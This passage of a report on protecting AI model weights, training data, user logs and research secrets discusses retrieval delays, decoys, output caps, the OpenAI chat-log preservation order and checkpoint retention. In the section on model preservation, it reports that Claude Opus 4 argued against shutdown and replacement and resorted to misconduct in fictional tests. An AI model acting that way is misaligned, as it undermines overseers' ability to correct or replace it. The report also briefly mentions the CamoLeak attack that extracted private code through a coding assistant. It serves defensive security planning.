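| None | 5% |
| 4 hours | 37% |
| 12 hours | 73% |
| 24 hours | 92% |
| 48 hours | 99.4% |
| 72 hours | 99.95% |

On these figures, the first day of waiting provides most of the protection and the third adds almost nothing. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) similarly assumes a fixed chance of detection each day in its model of theft.

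The 10% figure is invented, and it is plausible only if the alert reaches people who read it. Without an alert, discovery would be much less likely, since RAND observes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Even if half of all intrusions were discovered within a year, at a constant rate, the chance of discovering one in any given 48 hours would be about 0.4%, so a retrieval delay without an alert adds almost no protection.

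Treating the hours as independent also overstates the chance that a delay will stop a theft. An officer who reads a convincing request on Monday and sees nothing wrong will probably see nothing wrong on Tuesday. Suppose that half of all thefts are clumsy, with a 20% chance of discovery each hour, and that the other half look so ordinary that nobody would question them. The average chance of discovery in the first hour is still 10%, and the chance of stopping a theft with no delay is still about 5%. But with a 48-hour delay, the chance of stopping a theft is 50%, and waiting a month would not raise it. Beyond a day or two, the developer gains more by giving reviewers better information than by extending the delay.

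Nights and weekends reduce the figures further. If people read alerts only during an eight-hour working day, a 48-hour wait in the middle of the week includes only 16 hours when someone might see one, and the chance of stopping the theft is about 81%. A thief who gets his approvals at six on Friday evening would have the file at six on Sunday evening, before anyone had read the alerts. The developer can pay someone to watch around the clock or count the wait in working days, excluding public holidays.

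A long wait is a problem when the developer needs a backup urgently. NIST advises organisations to consider this risk where two-person approval could delay an immediate response to protect the public or the environment. But a thief will also claim that his request is urgent, so an emergency exception weakens the protection for every request. A second vault with a shorter wait has the same problem, because the thief will choose the faster one. It is better to restore a damaged production system from another production site and keep the vault for cases where a two-day delay is tolerable.

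### False alarms

Most retrieval alerts will be false alarms. If a developer has 200 legitimate retrievals a year and one malicious retrieval every ten years, its staff will see 2,000 false alarms for each malicious retrieval. With only five legitimate retrievals a year, they will see 50.

Even careful reviewers have trouble when retrievals are frequent. Suppose that they flag 90% of malicious requests and 2% of harmless ones, and that a developer receives one malicious request in ten years. With 200 retrievals a year, there would be 40 false alarms over that period and, on average, 0.9 real ones, so only about one flagged request in 45 would be malicious. After the first few dozen false alarms, staff may stop taking them seriously. With five retrievals a year, there would be one false alarm in ten years, and a flagged request would be about as likely to be malicious as harmless.

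The comparison assumes that reviewers stay equally careful, but they have much more time for each request when there are five a year than when there are 200. At two hours per request, 200 requests take 400 hours of staff time a year and five take 10. A developer with five requests a year could have somebody telephone the requester, speak to the project's manager and inspect the receiving machine every time.

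The best remedy is to retrieve less often, for instance by using an air-gapped room to store files that are needed every week. Switching off alerts for "routine" retrievals instead would be a mistake, because a thief would then make the request look routine.

A reviewer who sees one malicious request in ten years also gets little practice. The security team can provide practice by filing fake requests, with the key service set to refuse them in case everyone approves. RAND similarly suggests, for SL3, that security staff stage attacks to see whether employees report them. Ten fake requests a year would give 100 trials in a decade, and if reviewers caught 90 of them, the developer would know its detection rate for fakes to within about six percentage points. The rate for real thieves could be lower, because they may be more convincing than the security team. The result would still be a measurement,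 unlike the 90% and 2% used above.

### Decoy copies

A decoy copy avoids most false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to open it. RAND's example for SL3 is a fake set of weights on a poorly secured server that no employee can access. If anyone touches the files, the security team gets an alert. For SL4, RAND asks for high-quality decoys under heavy monitoring, but acknowledges that the idea is controversial and that many experts believe decoys are ineffective.

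Decoys are most useful against an intruder who doesn't know which copies are real. If he picks at random from three real copies and one decoy, he has a 25% chance of setting off the alarm, and with nine decoys he has a 75% chance. Someone who knows which copies are real can avoid the decoys. A dishonest researcher knows where his team keeps its checkpoints, and a patient intruder can watch which file the production servers load. This may explain some of the experts' doubts, since the attackers who worry developers most are the least likely to browse through files.

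Decoys need the right size and file format and a plausible name. They also have to stay secret, and RAND recommends that most employees neither know about them nor be able to look them up. But the inventory and the searches for stray copies described earlier ought to reveal them, and backup software and virus scanners may also trigger their alerts. A few people in the security team therefore need a private list of decoys, so that they can exclude harmless programs from the alerts and recognise when a colleague has found a decoy by accident.

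A developer can also list a decoy in the vault's catalogue, named, for example, after an unreleased model. Any request for it is either a mistake or an attempted theft. The software could then pause every pending retrieval until somebody has investigated. This would be too disruptive for an ordinary alert but is reasonable for one that should almost never occur.

### Caps on outgoing data

A thief can avoid all these checks by copying the weights over the network from a machine that is using them. A cap on outgoing data blocks much of this copying and forces large transfers through the approved procedure. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. This would complement retrieval delays, which work only if someone notices.

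For researchers who need to run their own code on the weights, RAND's SL3 benchmark suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. One example is a server that can send out at most 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour. RAND equates this with about 100 bits a second, but it is 111 bytes, or 889 bits, a second. The other example is a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with a fixed limit on the number of accounts, such as 50.

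These limits have to assume that the thief will take a reduced version of the model, such as the 4-bit one. RAND warns that part of a model may also be dangerous, and advises developers to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the model's size in memory, which is at most 0.2 TB for the 2 TB model. Compression research by Brown and colleagues, published in January 2026 and based mainly on small open models, also supports assuming a size smaller than the stored file's.

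| Cap | Output in a year | Time to send 2 TB | Time to send 0.5 TB | Time to send 0.2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 571 years | 143 years | 57 years |
| 1 GB a month, one account | 12 GB | 167 years | 42 years | 17 years |
| 1 GB a month, all 50 accounts | 600 GB | 40 months | 10 months | 4 months |

The hourly cap is strict enough for any of these sizes, since a new model is most worth stealing for perhaps a year after its release. The monthly quota is strict enough against one dishonest researcher, but an intruder who took over all 50 accounts could send out 0.2 TB in four months. The combined quota is far above RAND's target of 1% a year, or 5 GB for a 0.5 TB model. A developer that adopts the quota should therefore cap the total as well as each account.

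A strict limit on total output restricts some kinds of research more than others. If the effective size is 0.2 TB, 1% a year is 2 GB, and each of 50 researchers could take out about 3.3 megabytes a month. That is around 800,000 tokens of text, more than most people would read. But researchers who study a model's inner workings need its internal values, and a model with 100 layers and 16,000 values per layer produces 3.2 megabytes of them for a single token. These researchers would have to do nearly all their analysis on the protected machines. This difference may partly explain why RAND's experts disagree over whether output caps are workable.

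Capping outgoing traffic is even harder in production. A service that sends ten million customers 30 kilobytes of text each per day sends out 300 GB a day. A cap that allows this would not stop a thief who hid weights in the answers, because even 1% of the traffic could carry 0.5 TB in about 167 days. RAND still includes production in its SL4 cap, which covers every network connection from a protected site and might be 5% of the weights' size per year. For a site with the 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year, or about 800 tokens a second. A busy site would probably need more, and RAND says setting the right threshold needs further research.

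Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the output that leaves the protected area. Software inside the area can summarise results before sending them out, or remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. Developers can also move systems that exchange large amounts of data with the model into the area. They acknowledge that limiting output works only while models are much larger than the outputs people need, so if small models become dangerous, developers will have to find other controls. In 2025, Anthropic described its own limits on outgoing data as preliminary.

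A network cap doesn't stop anyone from carrying the weights out on a disk. At SL5, RAND would therefore cap the total data leaving an isolated network, including on disks and paper, at 50 GB a month. Several people would have to review each item, and any storage device leaving the room could have a capacity of no more than 1% of the size of the full weights. For the 2 TB model, that limit would be 20 GB, which allows an ordinary DVD but rules out most modern USB drives.

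## Training data, user records and research secrets

Limits on outgoing data protect weights because a thief needs most of a very large file. A developer's other assets are often small, or useful to a thief even in small pieces. The sizes in the table are illustrative.

| Asset | Likely thieves | Size | Can the developer replace it? | How often do people or software read it? | Best measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
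| Bulk training text | Rivals | 80 TB | Mostly, at some cost | Constantly in training, then rarely | Encrypted archive |
| Expert-written examples | Rivals | 1 GB | Only by paying again | In each round of training | Encryption, with a spare copy offline |
| User conversations | Extortionists, spies | 8 KB each | No, but it may not need to | Often at first, then rarely | Deletion |
| Outputs useful for imitation | Rivals | 8 GB per million answers | Yes, by asking the model again | Rarely | Deletion |
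| Research know-how | Rivals, states | From a sentence to many gigabytes | Usually, since staff remember it | Daily | Encryption and expiry dates |

### Training data

If the trillion-weight model were trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, at about 4 bytes each, its training data would take up 80 TB, forty times as much as the finished weights. Much of the text would come from the public web, where a rival could collect similar pages itself, so stealing the data would mainly save the rival the work of selecting and cleaning them. The developer could rebuild a lost collection by gathering and cleaning the pages again, although some would have disappeared.

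Training software reads the training data heavily until the run ends. After that, engineers need the data only for the next model, an audit or a lawsuit, so an encrypted archive suits it. The developer can delete partly cleaned versions because its software can recreate them from the originals. M3AAWG recommends encrypting stored training data and labelling it by sensitivity. It also requires engineers to check a hash of the data before training, since an intruder may want to plant errors in the data rather than steal it.

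Examples that a developer pays experts to write need more protection per megabyte than model weights do. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 worked solutions at $100 each. At 10 KB apiece, the 1 GB collection costs $10 million, or $10,000 per megabyte, compared with $45 per megabyte for a 2 TB model that cost $90 million to train. Under a cap of 400 KB an hour, the collection would take 104 days to leak, while a 4-bit version of the model would take 143 years. A developer that relies on output caps therefore needs a separate, much lower cap for the machines that hold such data.

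Training data can also contain personal information. M3AAWG tells developers to avoid including it and to let users request deletion of their data. Deleting a record from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, so M3AAWG also recommends differential privacy. It adds measured random noise, usually during training, so that the model depends very little on any one person's record. The noise generally makes the model somewhat less accurate.

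### User conversations and the GDPR

Criminals might steal conversations to blackmail the people in them, and a state might search them for dissidents or officials. Even a tiny fraction of the stored conversations is worth taking. If an average conversation has 2,000 tokens, it takes up 8 KB, so a thief limited to 400 KB an hour could still copy about 438,000 conversations in a year.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts how much of this data a company may keep. Article 5 sets out principles for personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. Under data minimisation, a company may hold only what is adequate, relevant and necessary for its stated purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. A chatbot company might apply the first by not recording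 users' exact locations, and the second by deleting its abuse-monitoring logs after a month.

Article 5 does not specify a retention period, so each company has to choose one and be able to justify it. Companies may keep data longer for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics, if they have suitable safeguards. They may also keep anonymised data, but conversations are difficult to anonymise. Removing a user's name does little to hide her identity if she has described her employer, illness and home town. M3AAWG warns that de-identified data can still count as personal.

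M3AAWG's guidance recommends encrypting stored weights but requires encrypting the history of what users typed. It also requires companies to publish how long they keep that history and to let users delete it. Logs must not contain passwords, keys or the usernames from failed logins. Excluding those usernames is sensible because people sometimes type a password into the username field.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the company's retention periods by product. When a ChatGPT user deletes a conversation, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. For business customers who use its API, OpenAI removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. Some of these customers have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which OpenAI never logs their inputs or outputs. Legal duties can extend both 30-day periods. The ChatGPT period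 starts only when the user deletes a conversation, so a user who never deletes any may have years of conversations in storage.

Deleting data sooner helps most against a quick theft. Suppose a service deletes every conversation after 30 days instead of a year. A thief who copies the store once gets 92% fewer conversations. A thief who stays for a year and copies new conversations as they arrive gets 395 days' worth instead of 730, which is only 46% fewer.

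Cold storage is a poor fit for live accounts, because users expect to reopen old chats immediately. A developer can instead use cryptographic erasure, which means encrypting each user's data with a separate key and destroying that key when the user closes the account. A billion 32-byte keys take up only 32 GB.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can stop a company from deleting data on schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In January 2025, the news organisations in the case complained that OpenAI was deleting chat logs that could be evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and numerous privacy laws, and by May it still hadn't said whether it would set the chats aside without a court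 order.

On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law called for deletion. She later said the order was "not forever" and the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

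The order did not affect customers with zero-data-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no logs from them to preserve. ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu customers were also exempt. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) generally ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also continue to preserve logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains, wherever the users are.

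In October 2025, OpenAI said that the remaining logs dated from April to September and that only a small, audited legal and security team could reach them. These logs include conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete, so a leak would be especially harmful. They also suit an offline vault, because they must be kept but nobody needs them for daily work. In *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, the court did tell OpenAI to draw two random samples from the preserved logs of users believed to be in the United States, but a developer could do that in one supervised retrieval.

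The two sides also fought over how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. Lee (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that the news organisations later asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search this sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected the proposal, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's existing restrictions protected those interests adequately.

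OpenAI says it complied and put controls on the data to limit copying and printing. It also says Anthropic had agreed to produce five million conversations in a separate case. At 8 KB each, 20 million conversations take up 160 GB, which fits on a memory card, so the sample's security depends on the copying and printing controls, not its size.

In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accused it of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it could search its training data and outputs for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied violating a preservation order. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, a decision without a full trial, according to *OpenAI quotes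 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

The case suggests that an automatic deletion system needs a way to pause for some records while it continues for the rest. A developer that tags its logs by product, country and date can propose that a court order it to preserve only the relevant ones. If it can't separate them, it may have to keep everything, and its stored data will grow for as long as the dispute lasts.

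### Data held by suppliers

Developers also give data to suppliers, whose copies may outlast the developer's own. In the breaches at Fireworks AI in October 2026, described earlier, an intruder reached customers' datasets and secrets as well as incomplete models. A company that adapts a model on such a service has to upload its training examples, and encryption can't fully protect them because the service has to read them.

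Shorter retention would have reduced the loss of any datasets left over from finished jobs. Suppose a customer uploads a new dataset every month and each job takes three days. If the supplier keeps every dataset for a year, an intruder finds 12. If it deletes each one when the job ends, an intruder who looks on a random day has about a 10% chance of finding one.

This would not have protected datasets in use at the time, or passwords and keys for active accounts. Issuing keys that expire within hours limits how long a stolen one works. Suppliers also have to keep some billing records for tax purposes, so the customer can only limit what it hands over, for example by giving a department's address instead of staff names.

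### Outputs that help a rival imitate a model

Distillation requires a large number of the model's answers, and a million answers of 2,000 tokens each take up 8 GB. Most rivals collect these answers as customers, but a developer's logs already contain both questions and answers, and may include material that customers never see, such as the model's intermediate reasoning. A thief who copies the logs also avoids the monitoring that might detect a suspicious customer.

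Stored logits, the raw scores for each possible next token, can reveal more than the text does. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 2 bytes per score, the full set of logits for one token takes up 200 KB, compared with about 4 bytes for the token itself. Developers should delete stored logits soon after the test that needed them. Even ordinary access to a model can reveal part of it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on research secrets, that researchers used such access to extract embedding matrices, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, from OpenAI models.

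Developers can delete most outputs because they can ask the model again. The new answers will be worded differently, so researchers should keep the transcripts that support an important result. Deleting logs quickly also makes it harder to detect campaigns to imitate the model, because these may look suspicious only when someone compares requests from many accounts over several weeks. One compromise is to delete the text but keep a summary of each account's activity, such as the number of requests per day and their general subjects.

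### Research know-how

Storage measures protect know-how least, because much of it is in people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. An insight might be a better way to structure a model, clean its data, train it or cut the cost of running it. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements meant that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. A thief with the chips, data and engineers to use a stolen training method could improve every model they build afterwards, while stolen weights give them only one working model.

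A research insight may take tens of thousands of lines of code to express, or a single sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong connection between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Limits on outgoing data would not stop such a leak, and deleting a document doesn't help if a former employee remembers what it said.

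The RAND report lists 44 attack methods in nine groups, drawing on 20 experts who took part in a 2025 workshop or sent in their views. Most of the methods come from RAND's earlier study of weights, but six are new:

- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets
- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing secrets out of staff in conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
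- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder

Encrypting and archiving files would do very little against the last four. The experts also thought that even amateurs could use several of the methods, including exploiting exposed passwords and former employees. These are the judgements of a small group, not counts of actual thefts, but the experts agree that people are the main weakness.

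Stored files still matter, because a thief who can copy a complete training recipe doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 US indictment of a man accused of uploading a technology company's proprietary information before leaving to start his own firm. The RAND report defines five security levels for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five categories of attacker as its levels for weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and builds on the matching level for weights.

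| Level | Intended to stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection on devices and networks that hold insights |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professional hackers | Disk encryption, need-to-know sharing, secure disposal of devices and paper |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Sensitivity labels, watermarks, few paper copies, secure deletion |
| ISL4 | Ordinary operations by leading states | Expiring copies, separate encryption keys for each group of secrets |
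| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Work only in approved secure sites, two people for each physical transfer |

A developer may choose different levels of protection for weights and insights. The report gives the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at ISL2, because it expects attackers to prefer the weights.

### Documents and code repositories

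The RAND report's main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups and giving each person access only to the groups they need. At ISL2, managers do this informally. At ISL3, each compartment has a codeword and a list of authorised people, and software enforces the boundaries. File labels can also stop a computer from copying a sensitive document to an unapproved cloud service. Some systems assemble the parts of a secret method only while a job is running, then remove the assembled version or restrict access to it.

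At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, which also protect its backups. Exports and working copies expire after a set time, when a project ends, or when a computer loses its network connection. Permanent copies are allowed only in designated storage. The developer can give each team a slightly different version of a document, so that it can trace a leaked copy to a team.

Stray copies of research secrets are harder to find than stray copies of model weights because they are small and have no standard format. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest looking in places such as abandoned code repositories, email attachments, chat discussions and drafts of conference papers. When a project ends, the developer could put one complete record in an encrypted offline archive and delete the rest. The record should include failed experiments because they can save the developer from repeating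 expensive mistakes, though they would be just as useful to a rival.

An AI coding assistant that can search the whole codebase may show programmers code from repositories they aren't allowed to open. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, called CamoLeak, that let attackers extract source code and secrets from private repositories. A developer should give each assistant only its user's permissions, and when it deletes a document, it should also remove it from the assistant's search index. At ISL4, the RAND report rules out assistants that send sensitive code to outside companies.

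The highest levels would make research much harder. ISL5 forbids remote work on the protected insights, restricts travel and may require staff to live on site. It also keeps people from working in several of the most sensitive compartments at once, although researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. The experts largely agreed that strong protection against states was necessary and would be burdensome, but disagreed over whether the benefit justified the burden in a particular company. That depends partly on how long an insight would stay secret without theft. Some insights give an advantage for years, but rivals find others independently within weeks, and for those even a modest delay to the developer's own research could do more harm than a leak.

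## Why developers keep old models and need quick access

Deleting copies and slowing retrieval both hinder people who need the files. Engineers restart crashed training runs, researchers return to earlier versions of a model, and production staff sometimes have to withdraw a faulty release within hours. Some developers have also promised to preserve the models they retire. These are good reasons to keep copies, but only a few require keeping one in hot storage.

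### Recovering a crashed training run

Large training runs are often interrupted. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's largest model of that year. Of these, 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. The chips work in step, so one failure normally halts all of them, and the run restarts from its last checkpoint.

How often should the software save? Let δ be the time that a save takes, *M* the average time between failures and *T* the interval between saves. Saving uses up a fraction δ/*T* of the running time. A failure at a random moment throws away half an interval of work on average, which costs a fraction *T*/2*M*. A longer interval lowers the first cost and raises the second, and the total is smallest when the two are equal:

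T = √(2δM)

Engineers call this the Young/Daly rule, after papers by Young in 1974 and Daly in 2006. For Llama 3, *M* was 54 × 24 × 60 ÷ 419 ≈ 186 minutes. If each save took one minute, the best interval would be √(2 × 1 × 186) ≈ 19 minutes, and saves and lost work would together use up about 10% of the run. Meta's chips were training productively for more than 90% of the run, so each save probably held up training for less than a minute.

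More recent runs save faster. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) analyses the training of a 102-billion-weight model on 60 servers in late 2025. The run ended abnormally every 56.2 hours on average, and a save took about 18 seconds in the main phase, so by the rule the best interval was 45 minutes. The engineers saved every 133.5 minutes, which by the same rule wasted 2.2% of the time instead of 1.3%. The rule assumes that failures strike at random, but operators sometimes stopped this run just after a save. Even so, the average loss was 0.98 hours, close to half an interval.

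*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes Ling-1T, a model with a trillion weights. Its engineers saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes and cut the time for each save from 269 seconds to 30. Under the rule, making saves nine times faster makes it worth saving three times as often.

The Young/Daly rule fits less well at the largest scale. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports that a Meta cluster with 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to restart, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Most of the wasted time then comes from restarting, and *SPARe* (2026) points out that the rule is meant for runs in which most of it comes from lost work. Salpekar and colleagues reduce the waste by training 10 to 20 copies of the model side by side. When a GPU fails, only its own group of GPUs stops, and that group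 fetches the current state directly from a healthy one. This raises productive time to 80%. They still write a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes, in case the whole system has to restart.

### Saving often and keeping little

None of this requires a developer to keep checkpoints for long. Once a newer checkpoint has loaded correctly, the older one is useful for recovery only if the newer one turns out to be faulty. Training software can already delete old checkpoints automatically. AMD's *Checkpoint management* lists a setting that retains only the ten most recent, and ServiceNow's *TrainingCheckpointConfig* keeps five by default, with an option to exempt every *n*th one from deletion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises engineers with 512 chips to save every five to ten minutes and keep the last three. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure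 at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves after every step, using less than 0.9% of training time, by placing backup copies on other machines in the cluster.

Checkpoints pile up unless developers delete old ones. In a training run that Lablup studied, the software wrote 523 checkpoints in 55 days, and stored data grew from about 450 TB to 963 TB, mostly because of checkpoints. Each checkpoint was about 1.3 TB, so keeping only the ten newest would have taken about 13 TB.

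Developers keep older checkpoints mainly in case a chip fault goes undetected, which is why the longer retention schedule includes a week of daily checkpoints. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical problems to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had suddenly become enormous. Finding the cause of an interruption took between several hours and several days, so a week is long enough for most such cases.

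Engineers also restart training from earlier checkpoints on purpose. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts in three months, about 17% of all incidents, mostly to change code or data. Sometimes they rewind several steps to check that the new code reproduces the old results exactly. The newest checkpoints are enough for this too.

These files have to be in hot storage, because a 24-hour wait after each of Llama 3's 419 unexpected failures would have added 419 days to a 54-day period of training. Researchers are trying to recover from failures without stored checkpoints, but *All is Not Lost* (2025) tested its method only on models of up to 1.5 billion weights, with simulated failures. For now, a developer needs about a week of checkpoints in hot storage and can delete each one after a week.

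### Studying how a model changed

Research on training is a stronger reason to keep old checkpoints. A researcher who finds that a finished model misleads its testers may want to know when the behaviour appeared. If it appeared once and stayed, she can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With all 2,160 hourly checkpoints of the trillion-weight model, she would need at most 12 tests to find the hour. With 13 weekly snapshots, she could find the week in at most four tests but could not narrow it further.

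The developer can't easily recreate the missing checkpoints. Repeating one week of a run that costs $1 million a day would cost $7 million, and the second run might not follow the first exactly. Salpekar and colleagues can make repeated runs produce equivalent checkpoints, but they do it on a single server and have to switch off some optimisations. Thinning out the series therefore loses information permanently, and nobody can know in advance which week will matter.

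Daily snapshots without the optimiser state are a reasonable compromise for a model that researchers expect to study closely. Ninety of them take 180 TB, which fits on about a dozen large disks, and seven tests would find the day a behaviour appeared. Researchers who need finer detail can often use a small model instead. A model with a billion weights has 2 GB checkpoints, so the full hourly series would take 4.3 TB, and few thieves would want it. Some behaviour appears only in large models, though, so it can't be studied this way.

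The snapshots can stay offline until a study begins. But each test depends on the one before, so seven separate requests, each with a two-day wait, would take two weeks. The researcher should request the whole series at once and work on it in an air-gapped room.

Other comparisons finish sooner. Developers often train a model on examples first and then with rewards, and Ling-1T's engineers compared checkpoints from the first stage to decide where to start the second. They looked for the checkpoint most likely to solve a problem in at least one of several attempts, because one with a high average score may have little room to improve. The candidates have to stay in hot storage during the comparison, but the developer can delete the rejected ones afterwards.

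### Investigations and outside audits

When a released model causes harm, investigators need to run the version that the customer used. A later update may no longer have the fault. The master file may not reproduce it either if the customer's version had its weights rounded to 4 bits, because rounding can change a borderline answer.

That doesn't require storing every quantised copy, because the developer can keep the master file, the conversion software and its settings, and the hash of the copy used in production. If anyone needs that copy, engineers can recreate it and compare hashes. If the conversion isn't exactly repeatable, the developer can keep the 0.5 TB copy itself in cold storage. The investigators will also need the filters, instructions and any search tools used with the model. These are much smaller than the weights, but people forget to archive them.

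A developer might give an outside auditor a better-behaved model than the one it released. The auditor can detect this by checking the model against the hash, if the developer gave the hash to a third party on the day of release. The auditor doesn't need to take a copy away, and testing the model on the developer's premises is much safer.

Researchers replicating a published result also need the exact weights, along with the test code and random seeds, but rarely need them quickly. A cold copy is enough for all of these purposes. Waiting a day or two for it makes little difference to an inquiry that lasts months, and investigators can start with the logs while they wait. Courts may set a longer retention period, as one did for OpenAI's chat logs.

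### Withdrawing a faulty release

Production staff can't wait like this. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced that the company was rolling back its GPT-4o model because it had become too "sycophantic" (it flattered users), according to LatestLY's report on the retirement of GPT-4. In August of that year, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, then reversed the decision within 24 hours after a backlash, according to Sources' *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup*. OpenAI could not have done this if its only copy of GPT-4o had been subject to the 48-hour wait in the example from the section on delays.

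A hypothetical example shows that the same 24-hour wait for an old checkpoint can cost a production team far more than a research team. Three researchers, who cost $100 an hour each, request a checkpoint. In the worst case, they do nothing useful for an eight-hour day, which costs $2,400, and the 64 chips they have reserved at $2 an hour each stand idle for the full 24 hours, which costs $3,072. The total is about $5,500. The production team needs an old checkpoint to replace a faulty update to a service with 10 million daily customers and revenue of $5 million a day. If the fault cuts revenue by a fifth, the wait costs $1 million.

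| | Research checkpoint | Production rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a 24-hour wait | About $5,500 | $1 million |
| People affected | 3 researchers | 10 million customers |
| Can staff plan around it? | Usually | No |
| What the wait protects | A version that no server is running | Very little, since the current release is on the servers anyway |

If the theft of the research checkpoint would do $1 billion of damage, the wait is worth its cost if it prevents at least one theft per 180,000 or so retrievals. For an old model whose theft would do $10 million of damage, it would have to prevent one theft per 1,800 or so retrievals, which is still a modest requirement. The wait for the rollback costs far more and provides almost no protection, because a thief who can reach the production servers would take the newer model.

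The developer should therefore keep the previous release in hot storage next to the current one. If engineers can switch back in 30 minutes, the fault costs about $21,000 instead of $1 million. One previous version is normally enough, and the extra copy adds little risk as long as it has the same protection as the current release. Faults that users notice tend to appear within days, so the developer can take the previous release offline after a month, which is a cautious limit.

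A model removed from one product may still be in use in another, so someone has to check before moving it to cold storage. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, for example, developers could still use it through the API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4 retires at the end of April*.

### Promises to keep retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025). The promise also covers models with significant internal use from then on. Anthropic will interview each model before retiring it and keep the record with the weights.

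It gives four reasons, and they don't all call for the same kind of copy:

- **Safety.** In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and it resorted to misconduct when it had no other option. A promise of preservation might make such behaviour less likely. A cold copy honours that promise as well as a hot one does, though Anthropic offers no test of whether the promise changes what models do.
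- **Users.** Some people prefer a particular model or become attached to it. Sources quotes a teacher in Texas who "cried pretty hard" over the loss of GPT-4o. Only a running model is any use to her today, but a cold copy means that the developer could bring it back.
- **Research.** Past models are worth comparing with present ones. Cold storage is enough between studies.
- **Model welfare.** Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls its most speculative reason. If they do, deletion can't be undone, whereas a file on a shelf leaves the decision open for people who may know more.

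Developers can easily afford to store old models. Storing three 2 TB copies of a model costs about $86 a year at the launch price of Google's Archive class. Keeping the same model ready to answer requests takes 25 chips, which cost $438,000 a year at $2 an hour each, not counting extra chips for busy periods. This is why Anthropic can promise to keep all the weights while it continues to retire models. It says the cost of serving models to the public grows roughly in proportion to the number of models.

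Anthropic has since gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, and to API customers who ask, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It makes no such promise for other models. Because Opus 3 is still in use, its weights remain in hot storage. But the model dates from March 2024 and free models have long since matched it, so the computing needed to run it is a bigger burden on Anthropic than the security risk.

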